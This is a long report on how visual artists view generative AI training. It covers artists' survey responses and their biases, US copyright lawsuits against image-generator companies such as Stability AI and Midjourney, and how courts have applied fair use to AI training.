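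Some artists expect to use image generators but want better terms, so using one doesn't mean they accept the developer's view of training. The designers and artists Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred tools such as Adobe Firefly, which they understood to rely on licensed or public domain images. The beginners in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to permission, payment and visible information about where the data came from.

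A smaller group of artists would let developers train on their work for free. Of Lovato and colleagues' respondents, 17.6% would donate their work and another 4.7% said they did not need to profit. Kyi and colleagues' interviewees all wanted payment, but some minded training less when it used things they had made for work rather than personal projects. A product designer in Canada felt detached from work done purely for a product, and the designer in France would have been "mad" about a company profiting from something personal.

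Donating a picture is a form of consent, so these answers don't show how many artists think anything on the open web should be available for training. That view has some force with artists, because they too learned by studying pictures they hadn't paid for, and copyright leaves everyone free to do so. Artists who make collages or fan art may also worry that stronger rights against developers would end up restricting artists. The usual reply is that a painter who studies other people's pictures does not then supply millions of customers overnight. That argument is more about scale and competition than about copying, and artists who agree on the facts can still disagree about it.

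### Who would hold the right to refuse?

Some artists doubt that stronger copyright would help them, because they don't own the copyright in much of what they make. Twelve of the 20 people Kyi and colleagues interviewed were employees, and several assumed that their company owned their work and could train AI on it. One programmer said that staff could not really say no to the company. A writer feared that publishers would sell authors' work for training and make derivatives of it without giving the authors a share.

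If an animation studio owns the drawings an illustrator makes for it, a law requiring AI developers to get permission gives the choice to the studio. The studio could license its whole archive to a developer, in which case the developer would pay the studio and the illustrator would get nothing. It could also train its own model and hire fewer illustrators. London Freelance Branch's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* lists five demands from British creators' organisations, beginning with "Consent first" and "Licensing not scraping". A deal between the studio and the developer would meet the second demand but not necessarily the first.

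This is a good reason to doubt that copyright alone is enough, but a weaker reason to oppose a permission rule. The rule would give a freelancer who has kept her copyright a right she could use, and denying her that right would not help an employed illustrator. The employee needs a contract term or a law that requires the company to get her agreement as well. Kyi and colleagues' participants asked for something similar: they wanted employers to explain in the contract how they would use the work. None of the survey results above measures how many artists fear that copyright mainly helps large owners.

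### How much the numbers can bear

People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Four out of five members of the Association of Photographers did not answer its survey, and nobody knows whether they agree with those who did. A bigger sample doesn't remove this bias, because if angry illustrators are more likely to follow a survey link, they will be as overrepresented in 25,000 answers as in 250.

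Two recent surveys show how much results can depend on who is recruited. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals, mostly in the United States, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited through flyers at an artists' convention, trusted contacts and social media, and asked most participants for proof of their work, such as a portfolio. Of these participants, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it in their work and 80% felt they were competing with it. *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (PetaPixel, 2026) describes a survey by VSCO, a company that caters to photographers, in which nearly half of working photographers felt positive about AI and only 4% had never used AI tools.

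The gap exists partly because "AI tools" can include software that sorts or retouches photographs. But each survey also drew on a pool of people that favoured its result. VSCO has an interest in photographers who want AI tools. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom is a professional illustrator, told people that the study was about effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted stronger and more negative views. They checked portfolios to exclude impostors, but professionals who had no complaint could still be underrepresented.

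On disclosure at least, self-selection does not seem to have created the majority in Lovato and colleagues' survey. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports results for 252 artists, the same number as in the survey's first phase, on matching questions. It probably uses the same data, in which case it adds no independent support. But if the data are the same, 81% of the volunteers wanted disclosure, compared with 80% of the full sample, so the panel members must have answered in much the same way.

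The organisations behind several surveys also have something to gain. DACS would expect to run the kind of licensing scheme that its respondents supported. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance that lobbies for authors' rights, took part in the Goldmedia study. These interests affect which questions people are asked, though they don't make the answers false. The photographers' association asked about compensation for "past infringements", which assumes that training was unlawful. Goldmedia asked about both benefits and dangers, and Lovato and colleagues asked both whether AI was a threat and whether it was a positive development, which let people express mixed views.

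The association's income figures deserve particular caution. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) says that members' income fell by 142% in a year, although a fall of 100% would mean losing all of it. PetaPixel reported a 10% rise from the same survey. It also gives a total loss of $1.4 million and an average of $48,000 per person, which would mean that the average is based on about 29 people. The opinion questions are simpler and probably more reliable, but they come from the same questionnaire.

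These surveys also don't show much about how illustrators differ from photographers or fine artists. Lovato and colleagues found illustrators less likely to support mandatory disclosure, but their sample included only nine. A joint report by British creators' bodies found that almost a third of illustrators and more than half of photographers had felt the effects of generative AI, according to IFOW, a research institute that studies work. Those shares come from separate surveys of each organisation's members, which The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* dates to between 2023 and 2025. The difference might reflect the year and the questions rather than a real gap between the professions. Goldmedia's respondents were fine artists, so their answers are a poor guide to what German commercial illustrators want.

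### Differences between countries

In Britain, Germany and Japan, large majorities of the artists who responded to surveys wanted developers to get permission. Majorities in Germany and Japan also wanted disclosure, as did a majority in Lovato and colleagues' mainly American study and every photographer in the British association's survey. Different organisers found these results in countries with different laws, so a single badly designed questionnaire is unlikely to explain them.

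The figures can't be used to rank the countries. The gap between 62% in Japan and 87% in Germany doesn't show that Japanese artists care less about permission, because the Japanese survey offered a ban as a separate answer. Anyone who chose the ban presumably also objects to training without permission, and adding the two Japanese answers gives 88%, almost the same as the German figure. The 27% who chose a ban also doesn't show that Japanese artists are unusually keen on one, because the German and British results include no equivalent option.

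Even surveys within one country can differ widely. bne IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises* reports that the Freelance League found about 12% of Japanese creative professionals had lost income to generative AI over the past year. A few months later, a survey of some 300 visual creators by the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association found that 22% had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. Conditions may have worsened, but the second survey also covered a narrower group of workers. A ten-point gap between two countries could easily come from a similar difference in who was surveyed.

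There is too little evidence to say what artists in most of the Global South want. Of the 372 people who told Jiang and colleagues where they lived, 28 were in Latin America, South East Asia, South Africa or Trinidad and Tobago. Kyi and colleagues interviewed a graphic designer in Sri Lanka and writers in India and South Africa. These people cannot represent their countries, and an illustrator in Colombo who sells to foreign clients online may have more in common with a freelancer in Bristol than with a painter nearby.

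Changes in artists' views over time are nearly as hard to track. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), which follows a group of Chinese painters, points out that most research records artists' attitudes at a single moment. Many of the most quoted figures date from 2023, when image generators were new to most respondents.

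## What have artists, photographers and studios won or lost in US courts?

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two illustrators, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in a federal court in California. They sought to represent everyone whose pictures the companies had used. As of December 2026, neither their case nor the later suits by studios, photographers and picture agencies have reached trial. So far, judges have mostly ruled on which claims may continue and what evidence each side must hand over.

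### Andersen v. Stability AI

The artists claimed that Stability had copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion. They also made a much more ambitious claim, that the model stored compressed copies of all its training pictures, which would make the model and everything it generated derivative works. But they conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture.

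Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, so their infringement claims failed. Andersen had registered some of her work, and a search on the website Have I Been Trained had found her pictures in the LAION data, so her training claim against Stability could continue. Orrick dismissed the claim about compressed copies. He let the artists rewrite the complaint but told them to explain what Midjourney had done with their works.

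The artists returned with more plaintiffs, much more detail and a new defendant, Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion. They gave examples of Midjourney imitating their work when somebody typed in their names. They also cited an experiment by Carlini and colleagues that recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Orrick let copyright claims against all four companies go forward.

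| Company | What the artists say it did | Claims that survived in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Trained Stable Diffusion on LAION pictures and released it | Direct infringement; inducing users to infringe |
| Runway | Helped to train version 1.5 and distributed it | Direct infringement; inducing users to infringe |
| Midjourney | Trained its own generator on LAION pictures | Direct infringement; false endorsement; trade dress |
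| DeviantArt | Offered Stable Diffusion to its users as DreamUp | Direct infringement |

The last two claims against Midjourney, for false endorsement and trade dress, rely on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. False endorsement means misleading people into thinking that somebody approves of a product, and trade dress is a distinctive look by which customers recognize a product's maker. These claims let the artists object to imitation in a way that copyright does not. But the artists would have to prove that customers were likely to be confused, a question that Orrick left for later, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

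Orrick permanently dismissed claims under a law against removing or falsifying copyright information, such as a signature or watermark. He read the ban on removal as covering only identical copies of a work. He also dismissed a claim that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves, because it repeated the copyright claim, but he allowed the artists to refile it.

A company that asks a judge to dismiss a complaint argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true. Orrick therefore assumed that the artists' description of the technology was true and asked whether it amounted to a plausible claim. The artists won access to discovery, in which each side must give the other documents, data and testimony. Orrick did not find that anyone had infringed copyright or rule on fair use, the main defence in these cases.

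The artists still have a lot to prove. For example, they alleged that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce protected parts of every one of their registered works in LAION-5B, partly because Carlini and colleagues had shown that it could reproduce some training pictures. In 2024, that was enough for the judge to let the claim proceed. But the experiment recovered so few pictures that it is poor evidence that the model holds a particular drawing by Andersen, and the artists will probably need tests on their own work.

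Orrick extended the timetable on 28 September at the artists' request and over Stability's opposition, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the hearing has moved from February to 29 September 2027. Orrick will consider whether the artists may represent a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial, which is called summary judgment. "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," he wrote. There is no trial date, and the case will be more than four and a half years old by the hearing.

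### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Their core allegation, as Yang explains in *Framing the Future*, is that the service reproduces and distributes pictures of their characters. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court combined the two in November. The characters in dispute include Darth Vader, Bart Simpson and Superman. The studios also allege that Midjourney copied their films and artwork for training, but Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that they emphasize outputs, both in this case and in a suit against the AI company MiniMax.

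This spares the studios some of the artists' difficulties. Anyone can compare a generated Darth Vader with the one in the films, and the studios don't have to work out which of thousands of training pictures the model learned him from. They also allege that a subscriber can get a character with a short prompt that doesn't name it, and that Midjourney displays such pictures to attract customers, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review The Media Empire Strikes Back*. Few artists could make the same case, because a generator is unlikely to reproduce a little-known picture and hardly any subscribers would ask for it.

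Midjourney's overall defence is fair use, and it has tried to support this by asking how the studios themselves use AI. It argues that if the studios train similar models on other people's pictures, they can hardly deny that such models make something new or that the industry accepts the practice. It also wanted to see every prompt the studios' lawyers tried while preparing the complaints, including those that produced nothing useful.

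On 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, gave Midjourney only part of what it had asked for. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, by the law professor Tushnet (2026), describes the ruling. On the first request, the judge held that whether a use is transformative depends on what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work, so the studios' own use of AI is not relevant to that question. But the studios must produce any documents showing that they approved AI-generated pictures or videos of the characters for consumers, because these could bear on whether Midjourney harms the studios' market. They must also produce documents about developing or training AI for that purpose, but they can withhold material about tools that are not meant to make things for consumers.

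On the second request, the studios have to disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints, along with the other pictures those prompts produced at the same time. They don't have to disclose the prompts they left out, because the judge treated these as lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit, which US law protects. Midjourney argued that withholding them could let the studios exaggerate how often it infringes. The judge replied that the missing prompts were very few compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works, which the two sides were arranging to sample statistically. Midjourney can also search its own records for what the lawyers typed.

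Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. The difficulty matters because a service that produces Yoda on the first attempt is very different from one that does so after 500. Still, a fair sample of subscribers' prompts should show how often ordinary users get the characters, which is more useful to know. But it would do little for an artist whose name subscribers rarely type.

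On 29 June, Midjourney asked the district judge to review the ruling. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, quotes the company's argument that the studios are "engaging in the very conduct they complained about", while the studios' lead lawyer has called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition". Both sides had finished their written arguments by late July.

The studios have done better at getting evidence. On 29 September 2026, the magistrate judge approved an order, agreed by both sides, that requires Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), the copy must include the captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The data will go to the studios' lawyers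 and experts, so it won't necessarily help other artists find out whether Midjourney used their pictures.

The studios could lose their claim that Midjourney is liable for contributory infringement, which means helping its subscribers to infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music. Midjourney then argued that the claim must fail because no evidence shows that it encouraged subscribers to make infringing pictures, as Mealey's reported in *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios answer that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In mid-October PayAuthors still listed Midjourney's motion as undecided. Even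 if Midjourney wins the motion, the claims that it infringed directly will continue.

### Registration and proof of use

Most individual artists have a harder time than Disney, starting with registration. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing, and a court can generally award statutory damages only if the owner registered before the infringement began. These damages don't require proof of a loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, a maximum that JURIST cites in *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*.

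The illustrator in Bristol may be able to sue in the United States without registering, because foreign works are exempt from the first requirement. She could lose that exemption if putting a picture online counts as publishing it in America, and US courts have disagreed about whether it does. She would still have to register to claim statutory damages. Without them, she could claim her actual losses and any profits due to the infringement, which for one picture of a fox might be no more than an ordinary licence fee.

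An artist would also need reason to think that the company had used her picture. Andersen could search for hers because LAION had published its list of images. The studios' lawyers will get Midjourney's later training data only because of a court order, more than a year after Disney and Universal sued.

### Similar outputs and missing signatures

An artist who sues over a generated picture, rather than over training, has to show that it resembles the protected parts of a particular work. A freelance artist alleged that the publisher Hachette had used AI to base covers for novels by Sandra Brown on his artwork. In the summer of 2026, a judge in New York dismissed his claims, at least for now, because the artist had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The same test would apply to an AI developer accused of producing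 an infringing picture.

Claims about missing signatures and watermarks have not worked well so far, even though they generally don't require registration and carry their own statutory damages. Orrick dismissed such claims in *Andersen*. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a Californian judge dismissed a Los Angeles 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta over copyright information allegedly removed from art used in training. The artist may file an improved complaint.

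### Suing as a class

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The lawyers usually work for a share of what they win, so an illustrator who couldn't afford to sue Google alone might still receive something. But a judge must first agree that the claims have enough in common to be decided together.

The photographer Jingna Zhang and other visual artists sued Google over its image generator Imagen, seeking damages and the destruction of infringing material, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *GOOGLE LLC AND ALPHABET INC. ACCUSED OF COPYRIGHT INFRINGEMENT*. In November 2024 the court combined their suit with one by authors. In April 2025 a judge rejected the plaintiffs' first definition of the class as "fail-safe", as Berg reported in *Google Gets 'Fail-Safe' AI Copyright Class Axed, For Now* (2025). A fail-safe class includes only people whose claims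 succeed, so if Google won, the class would have no members and nobody would be bound by the result.

Judge Eumi Lee heard the artists and authors' renewed request for class certification in February 2026. They argued that the case comes down to whether Google broke the law by systematically copying millions of works without permission. Google replied that it had acquired the works legitimately (Miller, 2026, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*). Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Lee questioned whether it would be practical, or even possible, to group potentially thousands of authors and artists into classes. For example, one illustrator may have uploaded her pictures to a Google service and accepted its licence terms, while another posted hers only on her own website. If the licence matters,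 the court may have to consider their claims separately.

Lee had not ruled by late October 2026. Seven textbook authors have since asked to join the case and lead a group of their own, and a hearing is set for 6 January 2027. PayAuthors reports in *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) that Google opposes the request and says the textbook authors' arguments support its view that ownership and licences must be proved separately for each work.

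Authors have had more success in a case against Anthropic over books from pirate libraries. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*, the judge certified a class and wrote that the wrong would be "straightforward to prove" for all its members. A similar class action would be harder for pictures from the web. A book usually names its author and publisher, but LAION's list doesn't name a picture's owner, and the website it links to may belong to a client, a fan or a shop. Some of the copying may also be covered by a licence, since not every picture on the web comes from a pirate site.

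Artists also received a discouraging sign in a case unrelated to training. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reported in July 2026 that a judge was inclined to refuse to certify a class of artists who accuse Meta of letting advertisers use their work, because she doubted that their claims were similar enough.

### Time limits

Copyright owners in the United States have three years to sue, so it may already be too late to sue over the first image generators. In July 2026 the car-photography company EVOX Productions sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face over about 104,000 photographs that it says were in the LAION datasets. Stability argued in October that EVOX had sued too late because both Stable Diffusion and the datasets were public by October 2022, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move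 to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The hearing notice gives the date as 11 January 2027.

Courts often count the deadline to sue from when the owner discovered the copying or reasonably should have. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* describes why this rule is hard to apply to pictures: even good search tools miss copies. EVOX, a business with a large catalogue, might have trouble explaining why it didn't check a public dataset sooner, while a painter who had never heard of LAION might have a better excuse. Artists whom the *Andersen* plaintiffs seek to represent may also have more time, since a proposed class action generally pauses the deadline for its members' individual claims. A developer who copies a picture again to train a new model commits a new act with its own deadline.

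Stability also argues that training was fair use, that users make the outputs, and that EVOX is trying to protect a "look" made up of white backgrounds, lighting and camera height. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. EVOX has also sued Google, Midjourney and Stanford University, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of 138 American suits as of 29 August.

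### Cost

EVOX has more reason to bring four suits than most illustrators have to bring one. If each of its 104,000 photographs counted as a separate work with a timely registration, even the minimum statutory award of $750 would total $78 million. The illustrator with one registered picture of a fox would get between $750 and $30,000 unless she could prove the infringement was wilful. She would have to pay experts to examine the model and lawyers to answer each motion. In *Andersen*, the order that moved the hearing to 2027 was number 764 on the court's list of filings.

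Even a large company can spend years establishing which court can hear its case. Getty sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023, and the two sides argued at length about whether that court had jurisdiction over the British company. Getty dropped the case and filed again in California in August 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World still listed it there a year later, assigned to Judge Thompson. Getty had enough money to pursue Stability in London at the same time. An individual artist could try the Copyright Office's small-claims board, which handles disputes worth up to $30,000 and doesn't require a lawyer. But the company can opt out, and then the artist has to go to federal court.

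## Is training an image generator fair use in the United States?

As of early December 2026, no US court has decided this, in either the artists' or the studios' cases. Fair use is the developer's main defence, and an artist who gets past the problems of registration, proof and cost still faces it. The law on training with other kinds of copyrighted work is also unsettled, as Williams (2026) reported in November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

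The main rulings so far are about text. In June 2025 two judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, though one said authors with better evidence would often win. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had copied legal summaries to train a search tool. Lawyers in the image-generator cases will cite all three rulings.

### The four factors and one portfolio

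Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair. A judge weighs them together rather than counting how many favor each side. Suppose an illustrator in Bristol had 60 pictures on her website. A company in California downloaded them and two billion other pictures, and used them all to train a generator that it sells by subscription. The generator can't reproduce any of her 60 pictures, but it can make new ones in the faded blues she uses. A publisher that used to commission book covers from her now generates them.

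The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The company is making money, which counts against it, but a court would also ask whether the use is transformative. In the leading case, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but the foundation had licensed it to a magazine to illustrate a story about Prince. Goldsmith licensed her photographs for the same purpose, so this factor favoured her. Courts now balance the commercial nature of a use against how far its purpose differs from the original's, as Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training* explains. In the illustrator's case, much depends on whether the judge says the company copied her pictures to find statistical patterns,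 which is nothing like her own purpose, or to supply publishers with pictures, which is the same as hers.

The second factor is the nature of the work. Copyright protects imaginative work more strongly than factual work, so this factor favours the illustrator, although the company's case is helped a little because she had already published the pictures. Judges seldom give this factor much weight.

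The third factor is how much of the work was used. The company copied each of her 60 pictures in full, and because the comparison is with each picture, it doesn't matter for this factor that they are a negligible share of the training data. Copying whole works doesn't necessarily rule out fair use, though. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, allowed a search engine to copy whole photographs because it needed them to make thumbnails.

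The fourth factor is how the use affects the market for the work or its value. The illustrator probably hasn't lost sales to copies of the fox, because the generator can't make one. She has lost the licence fee that the company might have paid, but counting that loss is partly circular, since the company owes her a fee only if its use was not fair. She has also lost commissions to new pictures that copy none of hers. This loss matters most to most illustrators, and judges disagree about whether it counts under the fourth factor.

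### Why two judges accepted training on books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the language model Claude. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" in a summary quoted in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025). Petersen (2025), a copyright lawyer, points to two findings behind the decision: Claude did not reproduce the authors' books for users, and it did not displace demand for them. The authors also feared that Claude would help people write competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

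Judge Alsup considered separately how Anthropic got the books. The company had bought some in print and scanned them, which he considered fair because the digital copies only replaced the paper ones. It had also downloaded at least seven million copies from two pirate libraries, according to his *Order on Fair Use*, and he held that it had no right to keep those in a permanent library. Courts had earlier allowed Google to scan library books for a search tool, but as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, the libraries in those cases already held authorised copies. Anthropic had none to start from, and it did not use every pirated book for training. Alsup called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company used the copies for training immediately and then discarded them. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that basis, according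 to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). The two sides later settled.

The piracy ruling would not help the illustrator much, because she put the fox on a website that anyone could view for free. It could be more useful to a picture agency if a developer copied its watermarked previews instead of buying the photographs, or to an artist whose work reached the dataset through a pirate site.

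Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but disagreed with Alsup about competition. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's model, Llama, could reproduce parts of their books and that they had lost the chance to sell licences for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments because Llama could not produce long excerpts even when people tried to make it, and because authors have no right to a monopoly on licensing books for training, according to *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*.

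Chhabria thought a third theory, that people would use the model to flood the market with competing books, was much better. But the authors had hardly argued it, and Meta's expert testified that releasing Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales. Without evidence of this kind of harm, Chhabria wrote, "the fourth factor can only favor Meta" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* reports that he expected plaintiffs with better evidence to "often win".

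The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* says that Judge Chhabria counted the public benefit in Meta's favour because the model would help people create new work. He didn't accept that making developers pay for training data would be against the public interest.

### Why Ross lost

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that answered legal questions with relevant passages from court judgments. It was not generative AI. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that it created no new expression and only returned text that judges had already written.

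Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train the tool. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. Many of the questions were based on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's legal database, Westlaw. The trial judge found that the contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

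Ross replied that its users never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that using the headnotes only in training was arguably a slight difference, then asked what the training was for. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

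Ross also relied on cases in which courts had let software companies copy a program because they couldn't otherwise reach the parts that copyright does not protect. But Ross's contractors could have written the questions from the roughly ten million copyright-free judgments that Ross had. They used headnotes because it was quicker, and the court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

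On the amount used, Ross said it had taken fewer than one in a thousand of Westlaw's headnotes. The court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. The market factor was easy to decide because Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

The three courts weighed the factors as follows.

| Factor | *Bartz* (copies used for training) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
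|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the developer | For the developer | Against the developer |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount used | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence | Against |

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and Brinsa warns against reading it as a ruling on ChatGPT. The trial judge had also noted that only non-generative AI was before him, although Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that the opinion barely explained why that mattered. Rightholders see broader significance in the appeal. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sums up the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third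 Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, objects that the court did fair use a disservice and should not have protected the headnotes at all. The objection about the headnotes is hardly relevant to illustrations, because a developer would struggle to deny that an illustration is original.

The reasoning about purpose in *Ross* could help artists. Developers of image generators also say that users never see the training pictures, but under *Ross* that isn't enough, because the court looks at what the finished product is for. The facts of the case help artists less, because Ross copied from one product to build a replacement for it, whereas an image generator learns from billions of pictures by millions of people. The Third Circuit's rulings also don't bind courts in California, where most of the picture cases are, though they do bind the federal court in Delaware, where Getty first sued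 Stability.

### Market dilution

The theory Chhabria favoured had appeared a month earlier in the Copyright Office's report on training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. But it thought the use was modestly transformative, at best, when a developer trains a model on one kind of work to make more of the same for the same audience. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model doesn't reproduce the works. It considered the use unlikely to be fair when a company copies from pirate sources, though it could reasonably get a licence, and produces competing work, and many uses fall between these two cases.

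The Office also rejected the argument that a model merely learns as a person does. It observed that a student can't rely on fair use to copy a whole library, no matter how much they would learn from it.

Under the theory of market dilution, generated works can harm the market for originals even if none of them copies an original. The Office relied on the broad wording of the fourth factor, which covers any effect on the potential market, and argued that imitating style could also cause this harm. It admitted that this argument was new. Chhabria said AI should be treated differently from earlier technology because no other use of a work had come close to its potential to flood the market, according to Legal Newsline. He worried more about unknown authors, who might never get noticed, than about famous ones.

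The US Justice Department took the opposite side on 1 September 2026, when it filed a brief in the New York case against OpenAI that called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. It argued that training and output are separate uses, so harm from outputs is irrelevant to whether the training was fair. It also argued that a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright recognises if it isn't substantially similar to the original (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The Department added that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The judge doesn't have to follow the brief, which concerns language models and written works.

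Four weeks later, *Ross* weakened the first of these reasons, because the appeals court judged the training by the product it led to. But *Ross* doesn't establish dilution either, because Thomson Reuters lost customers to the tool itself rather than to a large number of new headnotes.

The second reason is harder to answer. The law professor Sag (2026) writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that copyright protects expression and does not protect markets from competition. If another illustrator studies the fox and then sells cheaper book covers in the same faded blues, the first illustrator has no claim. Sag also points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide the case, since Meta won. Supporters of the theory can reply that the rival illustrator copied nothing and so needs no defence. The developer did make copies, and is asking a court to excuse them under a statute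 that requires the court to consider the effect on the market. On that view, lawful competition can still be a reason not to excuse the copying. The statute's text allows this reading, but no court has yet ruled against a developer because of it.

### Do generated pictures replace other pictures?

The evidence is better for pictures than for books. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, which are ready-made pictures that customers license for uses such as advertisements and websites. In December 2022 the platform announced that artists could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them, but it banned such pictures from certain markets. The researchers could therefore compare changes in sales and production where AI was allowed with changes where it was not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, would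 not affect the comparison.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates of the effect:

| | All pictures | Pictures made without generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Measured quality | +10% | +2% |

If both sales figures have the same starting point, then for every 100 pictures that would have sold without the new policy, 182 sold with it. Of these, 110 were made with AI and 72 without. Sales of pictures made without AI therefore fell by 28%, which artists can cite, while total sales grew by 82%, which developers can cite. Stanford GSB also reports that buyers benefited from more competition, variety and quality.

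The numbers are best treated as approximate. Some artists may have moved into the markets where the platform banned AI, which would make the gap between the two groups look too big. Others may have started using generators themselves, so the 29% fall may include people who still sell pictures. The comparison would also miss customers who switched from buying stock images to generating their own, if they did so equally in both groups. Commissioned work could be different, because a client who wants a specific picture can't get it from a stock library.

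Illustrators also seem to have lost attention. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after a major image generator launched in October 2022. It covers artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch, and viewers bookmarked their posts less often. Comic artists were less affected, which the researchers attribute to the need for a consistent style from one panel to the next. Some illustrators may also have stopped posting to keep their pictures out of training data, but that would not easily explain why their remaining posts got fewer bookmarks. The study measures posts and attention, so it doesn't show how much money anyone lost.

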